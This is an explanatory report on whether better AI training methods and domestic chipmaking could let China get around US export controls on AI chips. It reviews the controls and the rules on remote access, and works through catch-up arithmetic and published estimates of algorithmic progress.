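# Algorithmic efficiency and domestic chipmaking as ways around AI chip export controls

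## What is restricted, and what the two routes would replace

The United States and some of its allies use export controls to limit what AI hardware companies may sell to China and certain other countries. The controls cover the advanced processors that run AI models, the machines that make those processors, and the memory that supplies them with data. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first US controls in October 2022 and has extended them several times since. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the US controls are meant to keep companies headquartered in China from getting the compute that the most capable models need.

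Compute is the computing power used to train, test or run a model. Engineers count it in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Training is building the model, which takes a very large amount of compute over weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model for users, which takes little compute per answer but a great deal in total when there are millions of users.

A country under AI chip export controls can reduce its dependence on foreign chips by finding methods that get more out of each unit of compute, or by learning to make the chips itself. Nearly all the evidence on either route concerns China.

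### From lithography machine to data centre

An AI chip begins as a wafer, a thin disc of silicon on which a factory builds up circuitry in dozens of layers. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a coating, and other machines then etch away or deposit material along the lines of the pattern. The wavelength of the light largely determines how fine those lines can be. The better deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, known as immersion DUV, use a wavelength of 193 nanometres and shine the light through a film of water. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres. The factories that make the densest chips rely on EUV machines, which only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells. A factory without EUV can use multipatterning, which prints a layer in several passes to produce finer features than a DUV machine can print in one. Each extra pass takes time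 and adds a chance of error.

Chipmakers call each generation of manufacturing technology a process node and name it 7 nm, 5 nm, 3 nm and so on. The number indicates how densely the transistors are packed. It no longer measures any length on the chip, and one company's 5 nm may not match another's.

A wafer holds dozens of large AI dies, which are individual pieces of patterned silicon. The share of dies that work is called the yield. Industry insiders put the yield for advanced chips made with DUV machines at about 40 per cent, against the usual 80, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026). This figure is only a rough guide, because the insiders are anonymous, it isn't for a specific chip, and yield falls as dies get bigger. A factory with a 40 per cent yield has to process two wafers to get as many working chips as a factory with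 an 80 per cent yield gets from one.

The logic die does the arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of memory dies placed beside it, close enough to supply data as fast as it needs. Without HBM, the arithmetic units would be idle much of the time. A packaging plant joins logic and memory on a common base, server makers mount the packages on boards, and data-centre operators wire thousands of them into clusters. Training a leading model requires one large cluster, while inference can run on many small ones.

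| Step | Leading firms outside China | Chinese counterparts |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands), Nikon (Japan) | SMEE, Yuliangsheng |
| Etching, deposition and measuring machines | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Naura, AMEC |
| Manufacture of logic dies | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea) | SMIC, Hua Hong |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | CXMT |
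| Packaging | TSMC, ASE (Taiwan), Amkor (US) | JCET, Tongfu |
| Design of AI chips | Nvidia, AMD (US) | Huawei, Cambricon |
| Data centres | Amazon, Microsoft, Google (US) | Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance |

The two columns are far from equal, especially in the top row. Huawei's Ascend 950 AI processor is designed and made in China, but SMIC, the country's biggest chipmaker, produces it on imported lithography machines. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, from the spring of 2026, SMIC's 7 nm lines make wide use of ASML and Nikon scanners, and there was no confirmation that any factory used SMEE's scanner, the SSA/800-10W, in production. Yuliangsheng, a newer entrant, has an immersion DUV machine, and a Chinese EUV machine exists only as a prototype.

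### What the controls cut off

The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the first US rules, of 7 October 2022, and the rules of 17 October 2023 that reinforced them as limits on China's ability to both buy and manufacture advanced chips.

For chips the yardstick is total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022 that analysts use as a common unit, does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or about 15,800. (An "H100-equivalent" expresses any other chip's rated arithmetic speed as a number of H100s. It leaves out memory and networking, which can matter as much.)

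For years the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed it would refuse licences to export advanced AI chips to China. In January 2026 its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200, essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, falls under both limits. The exporter must certify, among other things, that the sale will not delay supply to any US customer and that shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of its US shipments. An independent US laboratory must also test the chips before export. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that President Trump had announced the change a month earlier, with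 25 per cent of the proceeds going to the US government. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remain banned, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

On paper, an exporter can still get a licence for the H200, but the trade had stopped by December 2026. Nvidia told its regulator in August that the Chinese government was restricting the sales, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong waiting for permission to enter the mainland, although US officials had approved ten Chinese buyers. Some chips did get through. Licensed sales of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, came to $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October. Then on 17 November,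 during a scandal over the diversion of its chips to China, Nvidia said that it was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products there. It gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

The most advanced chipmaking machines have been restricted for longer, and controls on the rest are looser. The Dutch government has barred ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019, and in 2023 it extended the ban to the best DUV machines. Chinese factories bought many of the machines that were still allowed. Hindustan Times cites an estimate that puts their stock of DUV machines at 340 or more, over twice what they had when 2023 ended. These machines need parts and expert maintenance, which the allies restrict differently. American toolmakers may not service equipment in China's advanced factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still may, according to ChinaTalk's June 2026 analysis,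 *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, is a bill to close that gap, introduced by members of both US parties in April 2026. That spring's version would prohibit sales of immersion DUV machines to anyone in China. It would also name five companies in statute (SMIC, CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei and the memory maker YMTC) whose plants could get equipment, parts and servicing only under licences that officials would refuse by default. Zhang (2026) explains in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* that allied governments would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, with a possible 90-day extension. After that, the Commerce Department would apply the restrictions to foreign suppliers itself.

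As of early December 2026 the MATCH Act is not law, but it probably soon will be. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Two other measures accompany it: the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to track where their chips end up. Negotiators have softened the MATCH Act's clause on servicing, so that ASML would need US permission to maintain restricted machines rather than face an outright ban. The White House can still seek changes, and the Dutch foreign minister said in Beijing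 on 25 November that his government wanted to stop the bill. Until the act passes, ASML can keep selling the DUV models that Dutch rules do not restrict and servicing the machines it has already sold.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the control list on 2 December 2024 through its rule *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024). According to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), the rule created or revised sixteen entries on the list, covering HBM, chipmaking machines and related software, and extended US jurisdiction to more goods from outside the United States. A foreign direct product rule lets US authorities claim control over an item from a foreign factory if American technology or tools went into making it. The US needs this power to restrict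 HBM because two of the three main suppliers are South Korean. The shortage that followed strongly affects how many AI chips China can finish.

A Chinese company can also design a chip and order it from a foundry abroad, a factory that makes chips designed by other firms. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out the checks that foundries and packaging firms must make on such orders. They must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. In November 2026 BIS removed two of the ways to overcome this presumption for designers in China and several other countries (National Law Review, 2026). TSMC and Samsung have since begun to pause shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi, according to a Financial Times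 report cited in ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*.

That tightening came as part of a larger rule on remote access, which means using chips in someone else's data centre, usually for rent. For years this was the obvious gap in the controls. BIS had advised that a company selling computing capacity as a service was not exporting anything, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Chinese developers who could not buy the best chips therefore rented them, mostly in Southeast Asia. BIS now maintains that its October 2023 rule covered such renting all along, a claim that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats with open amusement.

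BIS released the new rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad that it knows will give certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. At 15,800 TPP per H100, the threshold is about 760 chips. ChinaTalk gets the same number, and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats a figure of about 750. A cluster of 760 H100s is small. In three months at 40 per cent of its rated speed, it would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a tenth of the usual estimate for training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model.

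Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for buyers headquartered in the United States. Its practical effect is hard to predict. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) points out that BIS will decide case by case and has not named the factors it will weigh. As it stands, the rule does not cover data centres inside the United States or computing used only to recommend products or videos. Theimpact of this second exception could be large, because the operator of the two biggest sites in Johor, the Malaysian hub of the trade, earns 69 per cent of its revenue from a short-video company that ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance.

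ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up about a fifth of all Chinese compute, and a third of what is fit for training leading models, or some 1.2 million H100-equivalents. These figures are uncertain. ChinaTalk calls them illustrative, and in April it put the share of all compute at more than a third. If they are right, they show how much compute the two routes would have to replace. A developer that lost a third of its compute would need methods 1.5 times as efficient to make up the loss, or enough additional domestic chips to increase its remaining compute by half.

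### Two routes and three aims

Algorithmic efficiency and domestic chipmaking reduce Chinese developers' need for foreign chips, whereas smuggling and renting give them access to those chips despite the export controls.

The first route is to improve algorithmic efficiency, so that reaching a given level of performance takes less compute. Effective compute is *E* = *C* × *A*, where *C* is physical compute and *A* is algorithmic efficiency relative to a reference year. A training method that halves the compute needed for a given result doubles *A*, which gives a developer with the same chips twice the effective compute. The second route, domestic chipmaking, raises *C*.

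Whether either route succeeds depends on its goal. The least demanding goal is to reach a fixed capability, such as a model as good at programming as last year's best. This takes a constant amount of effective compute, *E*\*, so a developer needs *E*\*/*A* of physical compute. The physical compute needed falls every year as methods improve, no matter who improves them. This yearly fall is called catch-up progress, and it means that a developer with a modest, unchanging stock of chips eventually reaches the target. People who cite DeepSeek, the Chinese developer known for its cheap models, as proof that the controls have failed usually mean something like this.

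To match a leader that keeps improving, the follower needs its own *C* × *A* to equal the leader's. If both use the same methods, *A* cancels out and the comparison depends on chips. A follower with a fifth of the leader's compute needs methods five times as efficient and must keep them to itself, which is difficult because researchers publish and change employers, and developers copy one another. The relevant measure for this aim is frontier progress, not catch-up progress. Frontier progress is the gain in the best achievable capability that better methods bring at a fixed amount of compute. It also matters how that gain differs between a developer with many chips and one with few.

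Surviving a complete cut-off would require indigenous supply, meaning production that would continue if foreign machines, parts, materials and memory stopped arriving. Better methods alone would not be enough, since every model needs some chips and chips eventually fail. SMIC's present output does not qualify as indigenous supply because it depends on imported scanners. A working prototype of a Chinese scanner would not change that until factories could use it for high-volume production, which means steady manufacture at commercial yield and speed. Indigenous supply does not require parity with the leader, since a country could survive a cut-off with chips several generations old. China could also reach parity while still depending on imports.

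People arguing over H200 sales conflate these aims. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told US lawmakers in December 2026 that keeping his company out of China gives Huawei an opening to develop competitive products. Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, had written in January that China will build its "native chip industry" with or without American chips and will need "many years" to do it, as The Korea Times reports. Both men have a commercial interest in their answers, since Nvidia would like to sell in China and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers. They could both be right, because Huawei could sell a competitive chip that SMIC had made on Dutch machines while a native industry was still many years off. The time needed depends a good deal on whether a "native" industry has to make its own chipmaking machines.

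## What theory says efficiency can do for a developer short of chips

The identity *E* = *C* × *A* lets us calculate how long a developer must wait to reach a fixed capability. The result is less encouraging for a developer trying to catch up with a rival.

### The delay to a fixed capability

Suppose a developer with plenty of chips trains a model today, using compute *C* and methods of efficiency *A*. A second developer has *k* times less compute. Its methods improve *a*-fold a year and its stock of chips grows *g*-fold a year, so after *t* years its effective compute is (*C*/*k*) × *A* × (*a* × *g*)ᵗ. It can match today's model once that equals *C* × *A*. Both *C* and *A* drop out, which leaves (*a* × *g*)ᵗ = *k*, and taking logarithms gives the delay in years:

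*t* = ln *k* / ln(*a* × *g*)

If a developer has a tenth of the compute (*k* = 10), its methods improve threefold a year (*a* = 3) and it adds no chips (*g* = 1), the delay is ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1 years. If it also doubles its chips every year (*g* = 2), the delay falls to ln 10 / ln 6, or about 1.3 years.

| Shortfall in compute (*k*) | *a* = 3, *g* = 1 | *a* = 3, *g* = 2 | *a* = 10, *g* = 1 |
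|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times less | 1.0 years | 0.6 years | 0.5 years |
| 10 times less | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 1.0 years |
| 100 times less | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 2.0 years |

The wait grows with the logarithm of the compute gap, so even a drastic shortage adds only a few years. Having a hundredth of the leader's compute instead of a tenth only doubles the wait. A developer that loses a fifth of its chips each year without replacing them (*g* = 0.8) waits 2.6 years instead of 2.1.

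The result depends heavily on *a*, and researchers disagree about its value. The standard estimate is threefold a year for pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a mass of text. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, argues for roughly 16- to 60-fold a year when later training stages are included. That would cut the 2.1 years to between seven and ten months.

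The formula also slightly favors the follower. It assumes that every new method is available immediately, and it leaves out the time needed for the training run. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, allows about three months for that run. The formula also applies one value of *a* to every budget, although some improvements seem to help mainly at large scale.

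### Chasing a rival

When both developers use the same methods, *A* cancels out and the ratio of their effective compute stays at *k*. A developer with a tenth of its rival's chips would still have a tenth of its rival's effective compute after ten years of shared progress.

The compute ratio changes only if one side adds chips faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If both sides grew at that pace from a tenfold gap, with *a* = 3, the follower would always reach each level almost exactly one year after the leader (ln 10 / ln 9.9). If the follower only doubled its chips each year while the leader kept the 3.3-fold pace, the ratio would widen by 65 per cent a year. The lag would start at 1.3 years and grow by a little over three months for every year the leader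 advanced.

The identity predicts a steady lag of a year between two developers who have the same methods but a permanent tenfold difference in compute. Such a lag is therefore not evidence that clever methods have made up for a shortage of chips.

The standard model of this situation comes from *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). In it, an investment *i* buys an amount of compute *f*ₕ(*i*), which depends on the price and speed of hardware. That compute yields performance *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)), which depends on methods. Both functions rise over time, so the curve of performance against investment shifts both left and up. The leftward shift is the access effect, in which a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can reach it. The upward shift is the performance effect, in which any budget, from the smallest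 to the largest, buys better performance each year.

In their illustration, a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual all want Capability X, but none can afford it at first. After one round of improvements the large investor can afford it, after a second the company can, and after a third the individual can. By then the large investor has moved well beyond X. Such improvements can greatly widen access. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

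In the simplest form of their model, Pilz and colleagues assume that each budget stays constant, everyone gets the same improvements and nobody can use an AI model that someone else trained. They relax all three assumptions later in the paper, and note that the biggest investors have in fact raised their spending fastest, which widens the gap.

Export controls affect a different part of the model, the hardware function *f*ₕ. A Chinese company with as much money as an American one may still be unable to buy the newest chips, so its *f*ₕ rises more slowly or costs more to raise. Domestic chipmaking is an attempt to improve *f*ₕ, while algorithmic efficiency affects only *f*ₐ.

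### Ceilings, and what counts as a gap

The leader's advantage erodes if performance has a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of reading handwritten digits, where programs passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s and further progress hardly matters. A ceiling can also be practical: a voice control that needs to recognise only a few commands gains nothing from a model with a larger vocabulary. Once the leader is pressed against such a limit, the access effect keeps working for everyone else and they catch up. (The leader may keep its customers anyway, if it has tied its models into products that people already use.)

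Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, make a stronger claim, that diminishing returns will close the gap even if the leader's budget grows exponentially and the follower's does not grow at all. They measure performance by loss, which records how badly a model predicts text. Under a widely used scaling law,

loss = 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7

where *C* is effective training compute. The first term shrinks as compute grows, and the 1.7 never goes away. Their "meek" developer spends $1,000 on every model, while the leader starts at $1,000 and raises its spending 3.57-fold a year. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and methods that improve 2.8-fold. The gap in loss widens at first, peaks after a little over three years by their formula, and then narrows towards zero. With an older scaling law the peak comes after about a decade.

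The meek developer in this example gets better chips for its money every year, which export controls try to prevent. Without its 1.4-fold hardware gain, and with everything else unchanged, the gap peaks at about 3.8 years and is roughly 40 per cent larger at that point, but it still closes eventually.

A gap in loss may not be the gap that people care about, and the same three researchers have since qualified their result. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), written with two co-authors, they prove that developers converge on any measure that has an upper bound, such as a test scored out of 100. On a measure without one, developers converge only if it grows more slowly than log log *C*, which is itself very slow. The paper describes two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants each piece to be correct.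 Correctness cannot exceed 100 per cent, so the advantage of an expensive model fades. The other wants to hand over ever longer tasks, and for that engineer the larger model stays ahead.

The same data can be read as convergence or as a lasting lead, depending on how many errors a user can tolerate. A model that is right 99 per cent of the time trails one that is right 99.9 per cent of the time by less than one percentage point, but it makes ten times as many mistakes. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times the training compute.

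I would not rest much policy on the convergence theorem either way.

 It describes a limit and gives no date for reaching it, whereas export controls aim to gain a few years.

### Secret methods and borrowed ones

The ratio stays constant only if both sides also have the same methods. Pilz and colleagues expect secrecy to favour the leaders, which can afford the largest research teams and have become less willing to publish. OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture and data in detail in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023.

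Epoch AI considers three ways a follower might gain more than the leader. First, the follower could innovate faster, since scarcity may push it towards riskier ideas. But testing ideas takes compute, and the labs with the most compute produced the modern language model and the reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Second, the follower could copy the leader's ideas, although the leader can copy back, especially when the follower publishes its models. Third, the follower could train on the outputs of the leader's model, which is loosely called distillation.

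Distillation looks the most promising of the three because it mostly benefits followers. Epoch AI guesses that it reduces the compute needed across a broad range of abilities several-fold, though probably not tenfold. The evidence is patchy, and the savings vary enormously between tests. Because distillation needs a better model to learn from, it helps a follower close in on the leader much more than pass it. The leader can also restrict access to its best models.

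### The gap or the threshold

People who accept this arithmetic still draw opposite conclusions about export controls. *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary from the American think tank RAND, argues that efficiency makes having more chips more important. American companies with hundreds of thousands of advanced chips can apply DeepSeek's discoveries to larger models and run more experiments to make further discoveries. *Silent Saboteurs*, from the research firm Rhodium Group, also treats better methods as a complement to large-scale compute and expects leading developers to respond by building bigger models.

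Hampton (2025), in *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?*, points out that this settles the question only if relative capability is what matters. If the aim is to keep China from ever reaching a particular capability, efficiency is a way around the controls. Hampton uses the threshold at which a US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report their training runs as a proxy for a dangerous level. He thinks China might reach the equivalent within a few years through better algorithms, without advanced chips. Smaller specialised models may be dangerous well below that level.

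Supporters of the controls largely concede this. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) predicts that models of GPT-4's generation will spread by default, and defends the controls as a limit on China's total compute, not on any single model. The disagreement is therefore mainly about which harms matter most. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous whether or not a better model exists elsewhere. In a contest where each side's gain is the other's loss, such as high-speed trading, Pilz and colleagues expect even a slim lead to bring large gains. Some military uses probably resemble trading, but a weapon can also do its job against a better-equipped opponent.

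Even for an absolute threshold, a delay has some value if someone uses the time to prepare. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could look for dangerous capabilities in their own models and build defences before others catch up. With a tenfold shortage and threefold annual progress, the formula gives them 2.1 years to do so. Two years of finding and repairing flaws might help a lot in cybersecurity, but the same time might not help much in biology, where an attack may be much easier than a defence.

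### Training, experiments and inference

So far *k* has stood for a single shortage. But developers need compute for experiments, then for the final training run, and then for inference, and they may be shorter of it for one than for another.

AI developers use far more compute on experiments and other research than on final training runs. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that final runs took 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute budget, 22.6 per cent of MiniMax's and 12.3 per cent of Z.ai's. The rest went on trials, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that disclosed their research spending in stock-market filings.

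A follower that already knows what works can skip some of those trials. The estimates imply that MiniMax spent about 35 times less than OpenAI on all research and development compute, but only about 15 times less on final runs. This is at most weak evidence of such a saving, because the periods differ and about 40 per cent of MiniMax's training total comes from a rough guess about one video model. Without its video models, the share of MiniMax's compute spending that went to final runs falls to about 12 per cent, much like the other companies' shares. Z.ai is also a follower and shows no clear saving. Both companies still paid for many experiments, which suggests that copying does not make them unnecessary.

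During inference, a method that reduces the compute needed for each answer may also lead people to ask for more answers. If a developer cuts the compute per answer to a third and users then want twice as many answers, total compute falls by a third, but if they want five times as many, it rises by two-thirds. Economists call the second outcome the Jevons paradox. The Foundation for American Innovation appeals to the same idea when it argues that oil reserves would have become more valuable if Henry Ford had found a way to drive ten times farther on a tank of petrol.

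According to Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less*, better fuel economy has tended to reduce costs without raising total consumption, and most studies of modern energy markets find that the extra use encouraged by efficiency is too small to cancel the savings. But the essay argues that AI is likely to differ, because better methods make large training runs more rewarding and cheaper AI can replace other inputs, especially human labour. Spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while the compute needed for a given result was falling. This shows that efficiency does not prevent a boom in spending, though spending might have risen anyway. According to the essay, demand could also level off, as it did for ordinary computers, whose share of the US economy grew until about 2000 and then declined.

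Rising demand is good for a company that can buy all the chips it wants, but a company short of chips has to ration its service, raise its prices or take chips away from research. Reasoning models make this choice harder because their answers improve when they use more compute on each one.

### Whether researchers can stand in for chips

A country short of chips may have plenty of engineers, but whether they can keep inventing better methods depends on how far their work can replace compute-heavy experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* to learn whether AI systems that do AI research would run out of compute for experiments. The same quantity matters for human researchers under export controls.

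That quantity is the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. If compute becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to wages, a lab that minimises its costs raises its ratio of compute to staff by *σ* per cent. Compute and staff are substitutes if *σ* is above 1, but if it is near 0, adding more of one is of little use without more of the other.

If compute and labour have equal weight in the formula that Whitfill and Wu use, a lab with a tenth of the leader's research compute could match the leader's research effort when *σ* is 2.58 by employing about two and a half times as many researchers as the leader. When *σ* is 0, the lab would be stuck at a tenth of the leader's effort however many people it hired.

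Whitfill and Wu obtained roughly these two answers. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to compare each lab's compute per employee with the relative price of compute and labor. Their baseline estimate of *σ* was 2.58. An alternative version gave −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The two versions give different results because they measure compute differently. The baseline counts raw operations. These became much cheaper relative to wages, and the labs bought so many more that compute's share of their spending grew, as happens when firms can replace one input with another. The alternative counts experiments close to the size of a leading model, on the theory that a lab learns too little from small trials. As models grew, the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages.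 The labs still devoted a growing share of their spending to these experiments, which suggests that they had no good substitute.

Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at one-third of training compute for every lab in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Denain and Wu's later estimate for the same company and year implies a figure closer to nine times the spending on final runs. A wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true one had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. The assumption also fixes the number of near-frontier experiments by construction, which makes the alternative estimate especially fragile. The baseline estimate is sensitive to how compute is priced, and a different method lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89, which changes the result from substitutes to complements.

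Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. They would like labs to publish what they spend on experimental compute, by research area and over time. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that labour can replace compute more easily in AI research than estimates from other fields suggest, but *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest article published by Epoch AI, reports that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

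Automated researchers would not free a country from this constraint, because they run on chips too. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the number a lab can employ is its effective inference compute divided by the compute each one needs, so a lab with ten times the chips can run ten times as many. Epoch AI expects this to widen the gap in capability within a few years even if the gap in compute stays the same. AI's effect on research productivity still seems modest. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that productivity rises by about 9 per cent for each one-point rise on an index of model capability. That gain would have to reach about 15 per cent for progress to begin accelerating without additional people or chips. They also think the gain per point has been rising.

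## Efficiency gains measured from the records of published models

Better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor *a* each year. Researchers outside the AI companies infer *a* from public records of each model's release date, approximate training compute, and test scores.

### Two ways to get a rate

The simpler way is to pick a fixed score and list the models that reached it. A researcher keeps each model that used less training compute than every earlier one on the list, and plots its compute against its release date. If the first model to reach the score used 10²⁵ FLOP and one released a year later used 10²⁴, the compute required fell tenfold in that year. With more points, the researcher fits a straight line on a logarithmic scale and calculates the yearly rate from its slope.

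The alternative is to fit one equation relating score to compute and date across all the models. This uses models that set no records, which helps when data are scarce. But the researcher has to assume the shape of the relationship. Newer models also tend to have both better methods and more compute, so it is hard to tell which raised the score.

### Halving every eight months

The standard estimate comes from an equation. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected around 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 that developers had tested on one of three standard collections of text. They took a known scaling law and added a term for time to each half of it:

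loss = *A*/(*N* × e^(*pt*))^α + *B*/(*D* × e^(*qt*))^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model), *D* is the amount of training text and *t* is the date in years. As methods improve, models with the same *N* and *D* perform as if *N* were growing at rate *p* and *D* at rate *q*. Training compute is proportional to *N* × *D*, so effective compute grows at rate *p* + *q*, and the compute needed to reach a fixed loss halves every ln 2/(*p* + *q*) years.

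Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the equation and checked each against models they had left out of the fit. Their preferred version gives a halving time of 6.1 months, and pooling the versions gives 7.5. Their headline figure is about eight months, with a 90 per cent interval of roughly 2 to 22 months. At eight months, the compute requirement falls 2.8-fold a year, which most people round to three. The interval corresponds to yearly reductions of between 1.5-fold and 64-fold.

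RAND's claim that better methods cut compute requirements 262,000-fold in 12 years follows from the headline rate of one halving every eight months. Twelve years contain 18 such periods, and 2¹⁸ is 262,144. The result is very sensitive to the halving time. A halving time of 7.5 months would give a reduction of about 600,000-fold, and one of 22 months, still inside the interval, would give about 90-fold.

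Ho and colleagues made a similar extrapolation for 2014 to 2023 and got a 22,000-fold gain, but warned against trusting it. They did not see a gain of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data. Some methods stop helping as models grow, and others hardly help until models are large, so it doesn't follow that a tiny model with every modern improvement would match a very large one from ten years ago. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gain between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefit grows with scale.

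The equation also treats every lab as having equally good methods at any given date, a weakness that its lead author, Anson Ho, concedes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Parker Whitfill has argued that this false assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that true progress could be as much as nine times slower.

### Faster rates from newer models

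The 2024 estimate stops before reasoning models, and it covers only pre-training. Extending it is awkward because most tests become too easy within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by combining 38 tests. Many models had taken several of the tests, so the researchers could work out how hard each test was relative to the others and place 179 models on a single scale of capability, *C*. They then assumed that

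*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

where *F* is training compute, *k* is how much capability extra compute buys, and *b* is the quality of the methods. To estimate *k*, they needed models that differ in compute but share a recipe. They found three such families, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models in each. The average *k* was 0.168. Among models at the frontier of capability, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

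Most of the uncertainty comes from those twelve Llama models. The first Llama family alone implies a fivefold fall each year, Llama 2 a fourfold fall, and Llama 3.1 about a twentyfold fall. The researchers could not explain why Llama 3.1 differs, and they give an overall range of 1 to 50. When they estimated *k* from all models with known compute, they found a 2.7-fold fall each year. That estimate is probably too low because newer models have better methods as well as more compute, which makes compute look more useful than it is. Tracking the models with the best methods for their compute, instead of the most capable models, gave a ninefold fall each year.

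As a check, they also drew lines through models of similar capability. The median efficiency gain was about tenfold a year, but individual lines ranged from twofold to 400-fold. They considered this result unreliable and put it in an appendix.

A few weeks later, a MIRI researcher relied mainly on much the same procedure. He or she took compute estimates from Epoch AI, measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averaged ten tests, and drew a separate line for each five-point step on the index. The models dated from March 2023 to September 2025. The compute needed to reach a given score fell 16-fold a year on the median line. The weighted average, with weights chosen by judgement, was a 57-fold fall a year, the source of the "60×" in the paper's title.

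One line raises that average considerably. It covers the models that scored 45 or more and implies a fall of 30,000-fold a year, based on six models released within seven months. Without it, the weighted average drops from 57-fold to about 25-fold. The median of 16-fold barely changes, so it is the better summary.

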